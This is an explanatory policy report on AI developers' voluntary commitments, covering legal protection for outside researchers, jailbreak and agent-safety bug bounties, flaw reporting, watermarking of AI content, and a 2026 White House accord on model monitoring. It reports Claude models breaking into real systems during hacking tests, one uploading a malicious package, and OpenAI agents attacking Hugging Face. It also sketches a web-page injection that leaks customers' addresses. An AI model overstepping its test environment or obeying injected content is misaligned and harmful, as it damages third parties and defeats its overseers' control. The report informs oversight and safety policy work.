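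Several companies already offered some legal protection, mostly for conventional security research. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw its protection. Of the seven developers the group compared, only Cohere got full credit for a legal safe harbour. Cohere is also among the eight companies that scored no points for bounties, so the bounty scores are a poor guide to how safely outsiders could test a company's models.

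One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on people's conduct. Someone who published a dangerous method before the company could respond, or who took users' data, would lose that protection. This approach works reasonably well for lawsuits, where a court can examine the evidence afterwards.

Account suspensions are more difficult, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request, and the company has to decide quickly whether to block it. The group suggested that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research using Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to let others help decide whom to approve could instead offer a transparent appeal. Advance approval seems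 better for research that would otherwise trigger a ban, since researchers have no account during an appeal. But it might exclude people without the right institutional backing, such as the artist Midjourney suspended.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the group thought the exact scope remained unclear. No company could protect researchers from prosecution. The Justice Department had announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and the group wanted governments to give similar guidance on testing AI for illegal content.

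### The bounties of 2025 and 2026

Companies later began paying for reports of some unsafe model behaviour, but usually through separate schemes with narrow rules. Anthropic was an early example, offering up to $15,000 in August 2024 for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden questions. Participants tested an unreleased safety system. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that a successor scheme opened in May 2025 to test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The company also began accepting reports of biological jailbreaks that people had found on social media.

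In 2026 OpenAI moved further from its 2023 position. On 25 March it announced a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for flaws in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or shopping (OpenAI, 2026). In July it made a temporary bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

The table compares the main schemes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its other details come from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Quinn's reporting for the technology site DIGIT, Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

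| Scheme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security holes | $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account controls | $7,500 | Anyone |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information | $35,000 | Invited or approved people who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
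| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of model weights | $30,000 | Anyone |

The forum post lists Google's maximum reward as $20,000, perhaps because it leaves out a bonus for outstanding reports. Google's scheme also supports its promise to protect model weights by rewarding people who show that someone could steal a complete model.

The open schemes still exclude most jailbreaks. Google does not pay for reports of policy-violating content. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI has thus turned its 2023 objection into a requirement that the flaw have a clear fix.

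Some of these limits are reasonable. Without them, a company might receive thousands of reports of minor problems, such as a chatbot being rude. Restricting who can search for biological jailbreaks also makes sense, because a successful technique is itself dangerous. But the restriction means that only people the company has chosen can search for the most serious unsafe behaviour, and a non-disclosure agreement may keep them from telling anyone else what they found.

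OpenAI's payments suggest that the system works better for security vulnerabilities than for safety flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. The forum post found that the safety bounty had rewarded six reports, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment. The safety bounty had run for less time. The post dates its start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, possibly because it began privately. The post's most likely explanation for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also says that few people may have known of the scheme or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, or why.

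Google began accepting reports of flaws in its AI products about two years before it launched a dedicated scheme, and had paid more than $430,000 for them by the launch. The total is good evidence that Google used its bounty, but it doesn't show how many payments were for reports of unsafe behaviour.

By the end of 2024, most of the other signatories with bounties had extended existing ones to cover AI. Amazon's covered generative AI, Adobe's covered its Firefly image generator, and Meta's covered privacy and security problems in its language models. Microsoft had a new AI bounty, and a separate one for its Copilot assistant that came under the company's safe harbour policy.

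Contests are another way to pay outsiders. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported in October on a contest offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. A signatory could count such a contest towards its promise if it helped set the contest up, but probably not if outsiders chose to test its model on their own.

### When one flaw affects several companies

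Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can make shopping agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reveal a customer's home address, and that this happens on 30% of attempts. OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack of this kind to work at least half the time, so the report would fall short. Yet if each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried it on ten customers would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once:

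1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Google's scheme covers leaks of personal data and might pay a researcher who reports one. Anthropic's model-safety bounty covers biological jailbreaks, so the researcher would have to try the company's ordinary security bounty. Reporting the same weakness to three companies would take three reports under three sets of rules, and a researcher who gave up after the first would leave two companies uninformed.

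Longpre and other researchers argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then surveyed twelve reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, which would protect researchers who feared retaliation. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. The survey found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect those competitors too.

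Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. This weakens a bounty more than a low reward does, because researchers can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of.

The team responded with a single form, also called FLARE-AI. The researcher first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reports of such material to the proper authorities instead. The other answers determine which further questions appear. The researcher can then send one standard report to several developers, security agencies and databases, or download it without sending it.

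The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere and Nvidia. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, such as the model's exact version and whether the user had reached it through a website or another company's product. The designers compromised on a form with six required fields and up to thirty in all.

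A shared system could also give attackers one place to look for unfixed flaws. Longpre and colleagues addressed this by not storing reports centrally, though each extra recipient still adds a risk of leaks. Several organizations have agreed to receive reports through the system. The system doesn't require companies to fix anything, pay anyone or refrain from suing, so it would complement bounties and a safe harbour rather than replace them.

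### Why American policy left it out

Executive Order 14110 required nothing of private developers on this subject. The G7 code went only a little further by encouraging them to consider bounties, since governments could easily add that encouragement and companies could ignore it.

The order's legal basis partly explains the omission. Biden used a power to collect information, which did not let him require companies to pay outsiders or give up the right to sue them. But the Commerce Department could have asked companies how many outside reports they received and how quickly they responded, much as it asked about the security of model weights. Officials probably gave the subject less attention because they were concerned with the national security risks of the largest models, whereas most bounties cover flaws in products already on sale.

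A full safe harbour would also have needed help from Congress or prosecutors, because the threat to researchers comes partly from criminal law. A voluntary one would have been easier to achieve, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had suggested that the government promote it through the AI Safety Institute's consortium, to which all sixteen signatories belonged.

Later policy has focused on incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm or broken a rule. The FLARE-AI paper lists the EU's AI Act and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan among the frameworks beginning to require incident reports, although a plan cannot itself bind companies. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it may have no incident to report, and still depends on the company's willingness to listen.

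## Marking AI-made audio and images

Outsiders should find this promise easier to check than the ones on testing, security or bounties, because anyone with an AI-made picture and the right software can look for its maker's mark. It also has the highest average score in the study by Wang and colleagues, 92.2%. But half the signatories received their points because they had nothing to mark, and a mark can disappear before anyone looks for it.

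### Signed records

The most widely used form of provenance data is the Content Credential, a signed record that follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. For an AI-made picture, it works roughly like this:

1. The company's software writes a record of which tool made the picture and stores it in the file's metadata, the information that accompanies the picture itself.
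2. It calculates a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that would change if the picture did, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature against a public certificate, then recalculates the fingerprint to see whether anyone has altered the picture.

Changing a signed record invalidates its signature, but anyone can remove the record altogether. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists several ways this happens by accident, including uploading a file to a website, resizing it and converting it to another format. Someone passing off a fake photograph as real can remove the record without technical skill by taking a screenshot, which copies only what is on the screen into a new file.

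### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. A screenshot usually copies these changes along with the picture.

A simplified example shows why such a faint signal is detectable, and how editing weakens it. Suppose a detector compares 10,000 points in an image with a secret pattern. An unmarked image would match at about 5,000 points by chance, give or take 50 (the standard deviation). If the watermark raises the match rate from 50% to 55%, the detector finds about 5,500 matches, ten standard deviations above chance. Now suppose that heavy cropping and filtering scramble 80% of the points:

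(2,000 × 0.55) + (8,000 × 0.50) = 5,100

That is only two standard deviations above chance, and about one in 44 unmarked images would score at least as high. A detector set to avoid false positives would therefore report no mark.

Watermarks usually carry less information than signed records, which can list the tool used and later edits, but a watermark may survive if a website strips the record. Since May 2026 OpenAI has put both on images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, using Google's SynthID for the watermark. OpenAI describes the watermark as more durable but has published detection rates only for its newer text watermark, not for images or audio.

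### How eight companies passed with nothing to mark

Wang and colleagues divided the promise into four questions: whether a company marked audio, whether it marked visual content, whether it had a tool to recognise its own output, and whether it worked with others on common standards. The sixteen signatories earned 59 of 64 points. Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI together received 32 of those points by default because their flagship products did not generate audio or images.

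The study reports an average of 83.9% for the other eight. In its table, they have 27 points out of 32, which is 84.4%. The lower figure matches 26 out of 31, so the researchers probably left out Amazon's point for audio, which was also awarded by default because Amazon's flagship model, Nova, produced no audio.

Default points are harder to justify for the standards pledge than for marking. The July text introduces the standards pledge with "More generally", and a company can help develop a standard without having an image generator. If the researchers had withheld that point from the eight companies, the average would have been 79.7%.

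A company's excuse for not marking AI-made content can also stop applying. In August 2026 Anthropic, one of the eight, announced that Claude would attach C2PA records to the image files it produces, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

Apple scored zero, although its products generated images with AI. It had said it intended to label them in their metadata but had shown no evidence of doing so by the end of 2024, five months after it signed. This does not establish a breach, because a company that hasn't finished its marking system isn't overdue on any obligation.

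### Marks, checking tools and standards

The table compares the eight companies that made audio or images. The details for Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Stability AI come from Wang and colleagues and describe the end of 2024, so these companies may do more now. The details for Google and Meta also draw on two reports from August 2026, one by InfoQ (2026) and one by Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

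| Company | Marks | Tool for checking | Work on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID on most AI-generated images, audio and video | SynthID detector | C2PA steering committee |
| OpenAI | C2PA records and SynthID on images; SynthID on supported audio | Public tool for images, audio and PDFs | C2PA steering committee |
| Meta | C2PA records; visible labels on realistic images; a watermarking method for speech | Had said it was building one | C2PA steering committee |
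| Microsoft | Provenance data on images; watermark on one speech product | Public reader for Content Credentials | Co-founded C2PA |
| Amazon | Watermark on every image and video from Nova | Detector for an older image model, with an update for Nova under way | C2PA steering committee |
| Adobe | Content Credentials on Firefly images, and an app for adding them to other files | Public reader for Content Credentials | C2PA steering committee |
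| Stability AI | Content Credentials on images from its developer service; no evidence for audio | Relies on Content Credentials | Worked on adopting C2PA |
| Apple | Had said it would label images | No evidence | No evidence |

The companies have the best record on standards. Six of the eight sat on C2PA's steering committee, and OpenAI now uses SynthID, the watermarking technology of its direct competitor Google. Some of this work began before the promise, including the coalition Adobe started in 2019, but OpenAI joined C2PA's committee and began adding provenance records to its images afterwards, in 2024.

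The study found evidence that seven of the eight companies were marking images by the end of 2024, but its scoring was sometimes generous. It gave Meta the audio point for introducing AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking speech, which doesn't show that Meta applied it to everything its systems produced. The July text also calls for "robust" mechanisms, and a provenance record that a screenshot removes is not very robust. But the same sentence accepts "provenance and/or watermarking systems", so a company using provenance records alone can reasonably claim to have kept the promise.

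The checking tools were the weakest part in 2024. Meta received the point for tools it said it was building, and Stability AI for adding Content Credentials, which is a way of marking content rather than checking it. OpenAI's tool at the time estimated how likely it was that an image came from DALL-E 3, and the company offered it only as a research preview. OpenAI opened a tool to the public in May 2026, almost three years after the commitment was made. The delay didn't break the commitment, because the text sets no deadline and doesn't require public access.

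Even a good tool provides limited information. Suppose a journalist uploads a picture of a flooded airport to OpenAI's page, which checks the file for OpenAI's signals. If it finds one, the picture was, in the company's words, "generated by, or exported from" its tools, so a real photograph edited in ChatGPT might also test positive. If it finds none, the picture could be real, come from another company's generator, or be an OpenAI image that has lost its marks, so OpenAI sensibly draws no conclusion from a negative result.

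The promise also doesn't require anyone to preserve a mark. Meta, for example, runs social networks as well as image generators, but the promise covers only content from its own generators. A company in that position could sign every picture it generated, delete the provenance records from every picture its users uploaded, and still keep the promise.

### Why chatbots' text went unmarked

When the companies signed in July 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical barriers explained why text was left out. Those barriers were real but did not rule out watermarking text. According to Anthropic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed the basic method in 2022.

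A language model writes one word at a time, choosing from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", it could choose "grey" or "overcast", and a random number determines which. To add a watermark, the company replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match the results more often than they would by chance.

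The method works only where the model has several good ways to continue the text. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, which leaves nowhere to put a signal. Short passages, computer code and factual statements therefore hold a weaker watermark than a long essay.

Rewriting also damages it quickly. Suppose the calculation uses the four preceding words. The detector can then learn something from a word only if that word and the four before it all survive. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, the share of usable positions is:

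0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

About three-quarters of the evidence has gone, although three-quarters of the words are still there.

OpenAI had a text watermark by 2023. In August 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. The July 2023 commitments cover only audio and visual content, so OpenAI broke no promise by withholding the system. But the decision suggests that commercial as well as technical concerns kept text unmarked.

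Users had little reason to fear that watermarks would make the writing worse. Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between these and unwatermarked answers. But a company that marked its text when its competitors didn't might lose customers, such as students who didn't want their teachers to know they had used AI. A rule that requires every company to mark its text largely removes that problem.

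OpenAI changed course in October 2026 with a new text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that in OpenAI's own tests the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

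OpenAI set the detector to raise a false alarm on about 1% of unmarked passages. Suspicion could still fall mostly on unmarked work if ChatGPT wrote only a small share of the passages checked. If a university checked 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which ChatGPT wrote 100, the detector would correctly flag 80 at the 80% rate. It would also wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

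For this reason, OpenAI is somewhat justified in limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organizations. But this prevents most people who receive marked text from checking it. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID for text, has said it will offer developers a detection service.

### Marking becomes a legal duty

Biden's 2023 executive order assigned the work on marking to government agencies and did not require private developers to mark AI-made content. The binding rules came from the European Union and California, and both took effect on 2 August 2026.

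Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' text, image, audio and video output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. The rule exempts tools that only help with editing without substantially changing the material, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime. A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

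In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, stressed that the transparency duties had started on time. The EU extended the marking deadline only for systems already on the market before 2 August, giving their providers until 2 December 2026 to comply (Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*), a date that has now passed.

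A voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July (CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*), and Information Age names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that accepted it. Unlike the White House promises, the code is tied to a binding law. The European Commission judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50.

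The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment delayed it to August, which National Law Review attributes to a wish to match the European timetable. The act applies to generative systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and give users the option of a visible one. They must also offer a free detection tool.

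| | July 2023 promise | EU, Article 50 | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Audio and visual | Text, images, audio and video | Images, video and audio |
| Systems | Those within the scope clause and introduced after the company has a marking system | Generative systems on the EU market | Generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users |
| Deadline | None | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 |
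| Checking | A tool, not necessarily public | Marks that machines can detect | A free tool for users |

Under both laws, a company can no longer postpone its obligation by not finishing a watermark. If Apple's image features meet California's threshold, for instance, the company must already embed the kind of hidden label that in 2024 it only said it intended to add.

For text, the law is clearly what changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic gives the AI Act as its reason for watermarking Claude's writing, and applies the watermark worldwide only because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it by region. OpenAI is stronger evidence because it has the same technology everywhere but is turning on text watermarks by default only in the EU, where the law requires marking, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users. Elsewhere, it only offers watermarking as an option to customers of its developer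 service.

The evidence on images and audio is more mixed. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were marking images by the end of 2024, well before either law applied. The promise may have encouraged some of that work, but so may the companies' existing plans and the knowledge that European rules were coming. The latest expansion looks more like preparation for the laws. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio and opened its public checking tool to audio files. It did not name a law as the reason, but both laws took effect two days later, and California's requires a free tool that covers audio.

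The EU had still not finished its common technical standards for marking and detection when the December deadline arrived, 凤凰网科技 reported, so in some situations companies don't know exactly what will satisfy a regulator. Legal duties to mark content also do not make the marks harder to remove, but California plans to regulate the websites where marks get lost. From 1 January 2027, the amendment that the California Legislature passed will require large online platforms to detect provenance data in the content they carry. It will also bar them from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, as far as technically feasible.

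## The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, twenty months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary AI commitments. Six companies agreed to monitor their own models and have outsiders review that monitoring. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the accord to machines cleverer than people.

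### Early access for the government

The administration's approach had begun to change that spring. In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before their release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute saw this as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), which includes his statement, calls Anthropic's Mythos model a "wakeup call" because of the damage it could have done to the internet and national security.

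The executive order that followed in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The July 2023 text did not promise such access. By early July 2026 the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

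Officials were also using compulsory powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later that month OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Any company deciding whether to offer early access therefore knew what officials might do if it refused, which is why Lawfare's title calls the system "de facto" licensing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders have little way of knowing how it works.

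### Tests that reached real systems

Over the summer, several companies admitted that their models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. It had given Claude models hacking exercises and told them the environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real, but had not tried to hide what they did.

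Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

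The 2023 commitments were poorly suited to this problem because they treated testing as the safeguard and did not require companies to contain the tests. A company could give hacking "significant attention", as the red-teaming promise required, and still let a model attack a third party's server during testing.

### Four layers of control

The accord itself is one page long, with a second page for signatures. It sets out four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

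1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
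4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Most accounts use the title on the signed document, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the same four-point plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Suppose a model under test finds an open internet connection and breaks into a hospital's records. The monitoring should raise an alarm. If nobody notices for a week, the internal team should find out why and get the fault repaired. The auditor should then judge whether the repaired alarm is good enough, and the board committee should hear about the episode, not only from the executives who ran the test. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the hospital or the public, though other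 laws might.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. The model is sensible because directors can learn of problems from several sources. But financial auditors follow detailed published standards, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

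The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that companies had enough at stake to behave well. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also compared the document to a constitution and stressed that he had signed it as president (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*), but his signature does not turn a voluntary pledge into law. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that regulators could treat broken 2023 promises as deception. Regulators could try the same with the accord, but they would first have to show what a company had promised its "robust internal controls" would do.

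The accord leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). Its signatories committed to the steps whether or not that happens, but the companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last only until regulations replaced them. The accord is not a regulation and covers few of the same subjects, so it does not meet the condition in the 2023 duration clause. The five companies that signed both texts have therefore probably added to their 2023 promises rather than replaced them.

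### Who wrote it

The White House coordinated the 2023 talks, but the first draft of the 2026 accord came from a company. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reported that the idea grew out of a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, during a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch the following week. Stan also cites Politico's finding that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

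Zuckerberg had not been invited to the May 2023 White House meeting that led to the first commitments. His prominence in 2026 doesn't discredit the accord, and companies may accept a text from a competitor that they would resist from officials. But the accord's drafter also runs one of the companies it is supposed to restrain, which may help explain why it leaves every decision about a model to the company that built it.

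Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both had signed the July 2023 commitments, and those promises still stand. Of the sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI joined the accord. The sixth company to join, Elon Musk's xAI, had made no earlier promises to the White House, though it had agreed to the Seoul commitments in 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, the name used in later statements.

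### The two texts compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies, including Amazon and Microsoft | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Subjects | Safety, security and trust, from weapons risks to training for workers | How a company monitors its models, and who checks the monitoring |
| Stage | Mostly public releases of new models | Training and deployment |
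| Precision | Detailed lists of risks and measures, but no required test result | Names who must check the controls, but leaves their design to each company |
| Deadlines | None | None in September; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Verification | None | An external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a board committee |
| Red-teaming | Yes, with independent experts | In part, through monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
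| Protecting model weights | Yes, if unreleased | Not among the four layers |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | Yes | Not among the four layers |

Only the red-teaming promise clearly reappears in the accord. The accord extends it to models in training, which matters because several of the summer's incidents happened in test environments. But the 2023 promise required independent experts to take part in the red-teaming itself, whereas the accord's auditor assesses the company's controls. An auditor could confirm that a company runs a biological weapons test every month, and that someone reads the results, without ever testing the model.

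The accord's named risks also omit radiological weapons, self-replication and bias. The named risks are only examples, so a company can monitor the others too, but an auditor who found no work on bias would have little basis in the accord for objecting. A company might likewise count protecting its model weights as a cybersecurity control. If it did not, it would have neglected its 2023 promise rather than the accord.

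Public reporting is the other large difference. In 2023 the companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. Outsiders could therefore know that a company was audited without knowing whether it passed.

Six large developers have now promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators. Experts in the GovAI survey had favoured this step, but it was not in the July 2023 commitments.

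There appears to be no public evidence that the accord's drafters worked from the July 2023 text. Meta had signed the earlier promises, so people at the company knew them, but the reported steps in the accord's drafting were a dinner, a talk with Huang and edits by officials. The wording doesn't suggest copying either. The G7 code repeated whole phrases from the July text, whereas the accord's main terms come from corporate auditing. NPR notes that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had previously promised to. The companies' existing practices could explain this resemblance in substance as well as the 2023 commitments could.

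### Dates for some of the promises

The accord had no timetable when Trump published it. He said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. By December, an administration task force called the Super Intelligence Force was meeting with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and from a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

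| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance with the accord | End of January 2027 |

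These dates improve on the 2023 promises, which had no deadlines. In January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted. The Biden White House never gave the public a comparable way to check. The statement came nine weeks after the signing, so the administration at least returned to the subject.

Oddly, though, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The board committee could therefore hold its first review before the auditor has assessed anything, and directors would hear only from the company's own staff. The companies will only "aim" to hold even that review. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, adopt a short internal standard in January, brief its directors the same week, and meet every deadline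 without changing how it tests a model.

The statement also makes the auditor's role less clear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked, but in December the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models directly. Anthropic and OpenAI may argue that the evaluators they admitted in the autumn already meet the requirement, since the September text allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. That depends on what those evaluators are allowed to examine, because a group that studies only deception cannot judge whether a company's controls on biological risks work.

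### Supporters and critics

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and so did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had been urging the industry to slow down. Amodei added that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation.

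Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

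If OpenAI executives dismissed warnings from their own staff, as The New York Times reported, the risk to the company's reputation that Trump relied on was not enough to make them listen. The accord's board committee is meant to help in that situation by giving safety staff a way to reach directors. But a committee alone may not solve the problem, since OpenAI had set up a board committee on safety and security in 2024, before the reported warnings.

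Pascal's alternative is already partly under way. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack argue that a company cannot excuse a break-in by saying its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts can punish harm after it happens, but they are slow, and a victim has to know which company's model was responsible. The accord might help prevent harm if its auditors are good, but it does nothing for someone a model has already harmed.

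### Bills in Congress

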